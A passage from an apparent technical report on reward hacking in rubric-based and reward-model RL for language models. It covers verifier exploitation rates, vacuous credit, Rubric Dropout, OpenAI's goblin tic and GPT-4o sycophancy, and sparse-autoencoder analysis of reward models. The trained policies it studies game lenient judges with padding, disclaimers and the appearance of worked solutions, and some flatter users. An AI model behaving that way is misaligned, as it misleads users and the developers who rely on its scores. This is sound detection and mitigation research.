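Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, and each sum runs over all the criteria that the judges graded.

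Suppose a prompt asks how to take ibuprofen safely, and its rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, previous checkpoint | Verifier, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Names two groups who should avoid it | 4 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Advises taking it with food | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
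| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |

The training reward rises from 3/15 (0.20) to 14/15 (0.93). The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about the daily dose, so the exploitation rate is 5/12 (42%). If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 9/12 (75%), which shows how cautious the unanimity rule is. The credit for explaining when to see a doctor is also false, but it isn't new, so it doesn't count toward the rate.

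In a real calculation, the sums run over the criteria of all 300 prompts. Logging the denominator also helps, because a 75% rate late in training may apply to very little new credit.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they measured how often each verifier agreed with the panel's majority vote on the model's answers.

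| Run | Verdicts matching the panel | Criteria wrongly credited | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Weak verifier, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong verifier, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

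Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. The medical policies showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Using a larger policy, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, did not reduce exploitation under the weak verifier. The medical exploitation rate again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

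### How much of the rate is noise

Some criteria will look newly satisfied even if the policy hasn't changed between checkpoints. If the verifier credits a criterion on half of the policy's answers, and each checkpoint contributes one answer, the criterion will go from uncredited at the first checkpoint to credited at the second a quarter of the time. Judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated gradings. A training verifier with the same agreement rate would still give inconsistent verdicts on about 250 of the roughly 9,000 criteria in a test set of 300 medical prompts.

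Some of these accidental credits are wrong, and the error rates above give a rough idea of how many. According to the panel, the untrained model met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%, so it credited about 32.5% in all, and nearly a third of that was wrong. By the same calculation, 16% of the strong verifier's credit was wrong. These figures use majority votes, so they are not strictly comparable with the exploitation rate, but ordinary judging errors could account for most of the weak verifier's starting rate of 39% and perhaps all of the strong verifier's 15% to 21%. Mahmoud and colleagues take the strong verifier's rate as evidence that some exploitation remains, but the rate alone can't establish that.

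The trend is much better evidence. The medical rate rose by 26 points under the weak verifier but stayed within 5 points of its starting value under the strong one. A developer can also measure the noise directly by generating two sets of answers from the same checkpoint, treating one set as the earlier checkpoint's, and computing the rate between them. This control needs repeating during training because once the policy meets most of the criteria it can really meet, its answers mostly fail the rest, and any accidental credit for those is likely to be false.

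The panel makes mistakes as well. On about 3,200 verdicts per domain from medical and science experts, the panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak one 76.3 and 74.5. By this test the strong verifier was about as good as the judges checking it, so when they disagree, the panel may well be wrong. The panel does add independence, which matters because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller loss of quality than a judge from another family did. Experimenters can avoid relying on a panel by planting a known bias in the training judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, because they then know what the exploit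 will look like.

### Which errors the policy exploits

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe in one sentence why the verifier had failed in each case, and then grouped the descriptions into three families:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the verifier accepted an answer with only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported.
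- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related idea, or anything on the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. An alarm based on that mix would therefore not have gone off as the number of errors grew. The method may also miss some changes, because the descriptions had to leave out an answer's subject matter. If the policy had settled on a single stock phrase, the mix could have looked the same, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

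Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, study an extreme case that they call *vacuous credit*, where the judge credits a criterion although the answer completely omits what it requires. Its contribution to the reward is

$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k \in C} w_k\, m_k\, e_k$$

where $C$ is the set of criteria that require specific information or an action, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion, $e_k$ is 1 if the required content is entirely missing, and $P$ is the total credit available. An answer that names one of two required groups can receive a false credit, but not a vacuous one.

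To test how much the judge's credit depended on the required content, they took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit removed everything that satisfied the criterion and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases after the first edit and 93.1% after the second. For GPT-5.4-mini, a newer judge, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%.

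This is far worse than GPT-4o-mini's record on ordinary answers. In the medical comparison with the panel, it wrongly credited only about one in seven of the criteria that the untrained model had failed to meet. The two tests use different prompts, and the one with edited answers depends on GPT-5.5 having removed everything relevant. But the edited answers still have the right topic and tone, which a policy can easily learn to produce. A verifier's error rate before training may therefore be a poor predictor of its error rate later on.

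In Fan and Yoon's training runs, vacuous credit persisted throughout, and the share of criteria that were fully satisfied declined overall as the training reward rose. To address this, their method has the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether it is satisfied, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest. The full method also revises the rubric during training and adds a reward based on whether a second model can answer questions from the policy's response. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method scored 2.5 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, and removing the evidence checks reduced that gain by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

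### The overclaim fraction and Rubric Dropout

The exploitation rate measures newly added false credit. Yang and colleagues measure the accumulated amount with the *overclaim fraction*, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a gold judge rejects. In the ibuprofen example, if a unanimous panel rejection counts as the gold verdict, the daily dose and the advice on seeing a doctor are both overclaims, so the overclaim fraction is two out of five, or 40%.

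The overclaim fraction is closely tied to the gap between the two judges' pass rates:

$$\text{proxy pass rate} - \text{gold pass rate} = \text{overclaim} - \text{underclaim}$$

Underclaims are criteria that the training judge rejects and the gold judge accepts. After 600 steps of Yang and colleagues' medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the training judge passed 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge passed 48.7%. Overclaims made up 41.5% of criteria and underclaims 2.5%. With so few underclaims, the gap in pass rates is nearly as informative as the overclaim fraction, although it doesn't show which criteria were overclaimed.

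On medical prompts from outside the training collection, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score on outside prompts fell 22 points from its peak. Late in the science run, answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. It removes the same criteria for all rollouts of a prompt, so they can be compared fairly. A template that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only on steps that use that criterion. They offer this as a motivation for the method and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

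Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Overclaims fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. The peak gold score changed much less, so dropout mainly slows the decline afterward. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together added another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

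The smaller differences could easily be chance, because almost every setting had only one training run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts, whose two runs with half the criteria removed averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. Without dropout, the same model averaged 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

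Both measures require a stronger judge to grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then compute each answer's average log-probability per token twice, once with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and once with the prompt alone ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference over all the answers:

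$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\,(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}})$$

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable when the policy is given the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored them at 0.75 before training and at 0.79 to 0.83 afterwards, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

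Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise early in training will correlate anyway, so the position of the peak is a better test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, and in the medical run with the weak verifier both peaked at step 250. The training reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in all four runs, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers grew most under the weak verifier, where the gap stopped closing.

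At all three model sizes in the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in the panel's reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The benefit was modest, though stopping at the peak also saves the computing time spent after real improvement has ended.

The gap doesn't show which criterion the policy is exploiting. It also measures quality only by the rubric. In both runs with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even as the answers got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

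### When the rubric itself is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. That answer gets full marks if the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

To check for this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The same three judges made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the rubric rather than a difference in the judges' ability.

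They then sorted the criteria by what each one checks. The last column below gives each category's accounting share.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 45% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 24% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5% |
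| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 6% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −2% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 1% |

The first five rows reward an answer for containing something, and they make up 90% of the weight. Safety disclaimers account for 8% of the weight but 22% of the gain. A line about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Yet when the judges rated the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the safety rating fell from 5.8 to 5.6.

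Only completeness improved, from 4.6 to 5.6. Conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

As answers to a given prompt met more of the criteria in the first five rows, they tended to grow longer and make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise. Mahmoud and colleagues could see this pattern only by comparing answers to the same prompt over time. It disappeared when they pooled the prompts, because answers to hard prompts satisfy fewer criteria and contain more errors. Any monitor that correlates criteria with errors should also make the comparison within each prompt.

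Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical experiment with the same policy model and a different training judge. A stronger judge, working without the rubric, preferred the trained model on only 3.1% of prompts. They then changed the reward so that it also depended on the share of an answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct. The model trained with this reward won on 68.0% of prompts and met nearly as many criteria. Adding two general criteria against padding and errors instead raised the win rate from 3.1% to only 4.3%, and giving more weight to the existing criteria about unwanted content raised it to only 8.5%.

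*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to summing the criteria, which lets an answer offset a missed crucial point by meeting several easy ones. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were never used in training. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 steps, so the first rubric-free comparison should come well before the middle of a run.

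Giving credit only when a whole group of related criteria was satisfied, without changing their wording, restored the score to 34.9. Cutting answer length by 42% raised it only to 27.1. This fits Ryu and colleagues' results, since both successful changes reduce the reward for adding loosely relevant material. The two explanations could both be true.

The damage also depends on the subject. With the same kind of additive reward, quality on criteria not used in training fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose in writing. Rubric-free judges are not always reliable. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and another in only 1%, so a developer's conclusion about the same policies could have depended on which judge they used.

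## Testing one suspected trait by comparing matched outputs

Most reward models give only a score, without a rubric's list of criteria to check. But people who read a model's outputs often notice a habit, such as a pet phrase or a tendency to flatter, and want to know whether some part of the reward encourages it. Logged rollouts are usually enough for a first test.

### The comparison

The test needs a way to detect the trait. A text search will do for a word, while flattery takes a judge model, and someone should check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The developer then finds prompts for which the policy wrote some rollouts with the trait and some without it. For each of these prompts and each component $k$ of the reward, the *uplift* is the difference in average score:

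$$u_k = \mathrm{mean}(r_k \mid \text{trait}) - \mathrm{mean}(r_k \mid \text{no trait})$$

The test averages the uplifts over the prompts in a dataset, then repeats the calculation on other datasets. A component that encourages the trait should have a positive uplift in most of them. It also helps to report the uplift in standard deviations of the group's total reward, the units of GRPO's advantages. Running the same calculation on a few dozen neutral words, about as common as the suspected one, shows how much uplift occurs by chance.

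If a share $p$ of a prompt's rollouts have the trait, the trait's covariance with component $k$, used earlier to derive selection shares, is $p(1-p)$ times the uplift $u_k$. Under the idealised update in that derivation, the trait's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore rise at a rate equal to the uplift in the total reward.

The last step is to plot how often the trait appears at each checkpoint, with one curve for prompts where the suspected component applies and another for prompts where it does not. The second curve shows whether the trait is spreading.

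### OpenAI's goblins

The best-known use of this method is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and "gremlin" 52%, though neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

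The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. This concentration alone doesn't show that training caused the habit, because Nerdy's instructions asked for "playful use of language", which might be enough to make a model mention goblins.

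OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward component designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

The account doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. Searching many components makes it more likely that one will stand out by luck, but luck seems an unlikely explanation here because the usage data had already pointed to the same personality.

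### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. When OpenAI plotted mentions of goblins over training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Goblins could still have been much more common with the instructions. For example, mentions could have risen from 1% to 3% of answers with them and from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means that training added about the same amount to its log-odds under both kinds of prompt. One might expect this if the network had learned a general tendency to use the word and the Nerdy instructions only raised its starting level.

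Reusing outputs can spread a habit further. Developers often use one model's rollouts as examples in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If the reward has favoured playful answers and some of those contain goblins, the examples will contain goblins too. The next model then learns the habit by imitation, writes more goblins in its own rollouts, and may supply the examples for the model after that. Removing the original reward is then not enough, because imitation teaches the habit without any reward.

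OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward component and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of these and other creatures unless clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

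### What the goblin evidence leaves open

The audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured answers with goblins in them. It shows the direction of the uplift but not its size, because 76.2% is the share of datasets with an uplift and would be the same whether the uplift was tiny or large.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures or the playfulness that came with them. Answers to the same task can differ in many ways, and those with goblins were probably more playful overall. This distinction hardly matters for predicting whether the habit will grow, since rewarding one trait can also increase a correlated one, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. If the component rewards whimsy in general, penalising "goblin" may just increase mentions of other creatures, such as pigeons.

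Finally, OpenAI has not published a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward. The drop in mentions after the personality was retired shows that its instructions had been prompting many of them, but it doesn't measure the effect of training. Later models won't isolate the reward's effect either, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together. The feedback loop plausibly explains how the habit reached GPT-5.5, but its share of the increase is unknown.

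*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows at small scale what such a removal test can establish. Kim and Choi used GRPO to train models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge for each run was a copy of the same model, instructed or fine-tuned to love a particular animal. They paired runs that started from the same weights but had judges with different favourite animals.

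In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the trained model's own preference moved detectably towards its judge's favourite. In two combinations, the researchers also trained on a reward with only the part that differed between the two judges removed, and the effect disappeared. The shifts were small. In four of the successful combinations, all with the same model and type of judge, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between paired runs by 4% to 18%.

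The rules for the lists blocked the animals' names, so a text search of the rollouts would have found nothing. *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI case, argues that the company noticed its problem only because the habit involved a single noun. It predicts that most such habits will be harder to spot, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question. That seems right, so matched comparison is mainly a way to test suspicions that come from elsewhere.

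### Changing only the trait

To separate the effect of goblins on the reward from that of playfulness, a developer can edit the outputs and score them again. One version of an answer might say that there is a bug in the user's loop, a second that the loop has had too much coffee, and a third that a goblin has moved into it. The gap between the first two scores estimates the effect of playfulness, and the gap between the last two estimates the effect of the goblin. Editing also works while a trait is still rare. If a trait appears in one rollout in a thousand, only about 6% of groups of 64 rollouts will contain an example to compare, but an editor can add the trait to any answer.

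It is hard to change only the suspected trait. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite texts to alter one attribute and found that it also corrected typos. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, a property that should not affect the reward. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The version rewritten to begin with a consonant had no typos and scored −5.6, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

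The solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, still without typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. This works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions and those changes add to the score independently of the trait. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

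When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much larger when they compared naturally occurring answers than when they used rewriting. A developer relying on the first method might have spent a lot of effort correcting a preference for long answers that was mostly a preference for something else.

A real pattern in the training data may not affect the model trained on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for superficial cues in a dataset where models judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They then edited out each cue and checked whether the model's prediction changed. The edits confirmed nine of ten suspected cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data. They also looked for cues in data for comparing reward models, but did not run the editing test there.

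Some edits don't need a language model. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) took correct answers sampled during training and used fixed rules to make them wrong, for example by replacing the final number or changing `==` to `!=` in a program. It also added a harmless prefix to the correct and incorrect versions. Making an answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding the prefix did, and the correct version scored highest in at least 91.5% of comparisons in every domain. However, a new final number also contradicts the working above it, so the contradiction might be what lowered the reward.

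### RewardExplainer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, built edited pairs into a system that explains a reward model's preferences. Given two answers to the same prompt, a language model proposes traits that might explain why one scored higher. A second model then makes two edits for each trait $m$. It adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scoring answer $y^H$, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both results:

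$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L), \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H)$$

The explanation passes if the first difference is positive and the second is negative. He and colleagues then train the explaining model to prefer explanations that pass.

One example uses the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is −1. A reward model gave 4.8 to an answer that worked step by step to $v = 24$, and 2.4 to one that just stated $v = 4$. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the explanation from the long answer lowered its score by 3.6. Both answers were wrong, so the reward model was apparently rewarding the appearance of a worked solution, which a policy could learn to produce without solving the problem.

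On 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained system's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the size of the explainer. GPT-4o proposed explanations without this training, and 35% to 38% of them passed. Because more than half of even the trained system's explanations failed at least one test, a plausible explanation from a language model needs checking before anyone acts on it.

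The test is also easy to pass, because even a tiny movement in the right direction counts. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a more informative measure. It records how far an edit changes an answer's lead over a fixed rival, and whether the rival overtakes it. However, its formula assigns a sensitivity of zero when no valid edit is available. A monitor should record such cases as missing, because the untested trait may still be harmful.

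Small edits can still have side effects. In another of He and colleagues' examples, an edit meant to name the source of the information changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2, but the edit had also corrected a singular to a plural. Double rewriting and averaging over many answers would both help here.

To repair a reward model, He and colleagues kept only traits that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with people. They added these traits to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. For one model, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the traits. They did not train a policy against the repaired models.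 Reber and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far a reward model's sensitivity to a trait carries over to the behaviour of a policy trained on that model, so it is worth continuing to plot the trait's frequency as well.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious failure with a trait that a word search could not find. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

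OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward component, which had been limiting sycophancy.

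Because uplifts add, two changes that each leave a trait penalised can reward it when combined, and testing them separately would miss this. Suppose flattering answers score 0.20 lower than others on the main component. One new component favours them by 0.15 after weighting, and another by 0.10. Adding either one alone leaves flattery with a net penalty, of 0.05 or 0.10, but adding both gives it a net reward of 0.05. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has published no uplifts for the case, so the thumbs ratings are only a suspected cause. A developer who tests changes separately and then combines them, as OpenAI did, needs to compute the uplift again for the combined reward.

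The checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new component rewarded, so it was a poor way to judge the component's effect. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update based on the user results.

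The company had measured the goblin habit months before it found the cause, but it had not run a comparison to link the trait to a component of the reward. Running one in November 2025 might have kept goblins out of GPT-5.5's training data. For sycophancy, there was no way to detect flattery, so there was nothing to compare. In both cases, people noticed the habit before it showed up in any metric.

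## Breaking an opaque reward model into features

If the reward is a single number from a neural network and nobody has noticed an odd habit in the agent, the developer has no suspected trait to compare. The developer can instead find out which properties of an output raise or lower the score, and track which of those properties become more common during training.

### From one score to a sum

A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. This sum is hard to interpret because each number usually responds to many unrelated properties of the text, and each property affects many of the numbers.

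A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite the list in more readable terms. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of activations $f_i$, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $h$ by adding up a fixed direction $d_i$ for each feature, multiplied by that feature's activation:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$ while allowing only a few features, perhaps 64 out of 16,384, to be active at once. Under that limit, many features come to represent something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a line of code. Nobody has to specify the features in advance, so the method can find a trait that no one suspected.

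Because the last layer is linear, rewriting $h$ also splits the score:

$$r = \sum_i a_i f_i + c + e, \qquad a_i = w^\top d_i$$

The weight $a_i$ is the same for every output, the activation $f_i$ depends on the output, and their product is the feature's *contribution*. The constant $c$ is $w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b$. The last term, $e = w^\top(h - \hat{h})$, is the part of the score that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the same formula as an approximation, without $e$. Logging $e$ is better because a large error means the features don't account for the score.

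Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise, and the reward model gives an answer 2.80. A scorecard for that answer might look like this, with invented numbers and far fewer active features than usual:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific cause | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Numbered steps | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cheerful opening | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
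| Hedging | 1.0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Constant | | | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 2.80 |

The numbered steps and the cheerful opening together add 1.35 to the reward. If another answer had the same scorecard without those two features, the reward model would predict that people prefer the first answer 79% of the time.

### What a contribution measures

Deleting a feature from $h$ lowers the score by exactly its contribution, since only the weighted sum comes after $h$. If we instead delete the cheerful opening from the text, the network processes a different answer from the beginning, so other features might also become more or less active.

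Nadaf shows that the parts of a reward model that contribute most to its score aren't necessarily the ones with the largest causal effect. For two open models, Skywork and ArmoRM, Nadaf calculated how much the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer added to the score. Nadaf then swapped each part's output between a better and a worse answer and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. The result doesn't carry over directly to a last-layer scorecard, because these were parts of the network rather than autoencoder features, and later layers could compensate for a swap. It is still a good reason to check large contributions with edited pairs of answers.

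A last-layer scorecard needs an autoencoder trained on the reward model's own activations, even though training one takes a lot of text. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead applied published autoencoders, made for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, to reward models built from it. Reconstruction was good up to layer 9 of the 32 and then deteriorated sharply, probably because the later layers had changed most when developers turned the language model into a reward model. Even in the good layers, replacing the activations with their reconstructions moved the score by between 0.65 and 1.14 on average.

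### Evidence from SARM, SAFER and SteerRM

Building the autoencoder into the reward model removes the reconstruction error. Zhang, Shi and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) with a design called SARM, which keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes their output through the encoder and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features. They trained the autoencoder on web text, then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it and the weights above it on human preferences.

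SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out better answers, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters as SARM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random one of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. A readable reward model can be as accurate as an opaque one, but a developer has to adopt it before the training run starts.

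In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary reward models they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers, mostly about safety. Their autoencoder reads activations three quarters of the way through the network, so its features don't add up to the score. They ranked features by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32.

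To test whether these features mattered, the researchers used them to find the 5% of training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, reversed the preferences in those pairs and trained a new reward model. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score on ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Reversing a random 5% left safety at 92.8. Reversing the pairs with the largest differences in reward lowered safety to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. The pairs found with the 32 features were evidently the ones that trained the reward model on safety in particular.

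In a smaller test, multiplying the activation of one safety feature by five raised scores for preferred answers by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 chat pairs.

Sun and colleagues looked for features that respond to formatting by generating 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and the other in plain text. They selected ten features that were consistently more active for Markdown. Setting those features to zero in six reward models raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the right answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 point where the formatting was the same. This is roughly what should happen if the features mainly encoded a preference for formatting.

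Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an autoencoder, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this subtraction changed the activations for every answer, including those with no Markdown to remove. Removing only each answer's own component along that direction would have been a fairer comparison.

The same feature can matter much more to one reward model than to another. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the ten features they had found in Skywork in another reward model from the same family, Tulu, Tulu's overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Suppressing features chosen for Tulu had raised it to 68.1%. A developer who retrains the reward model has to recalculate the weights and probably retrain the autoencoder.

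### Traits that don't have a feature of their own

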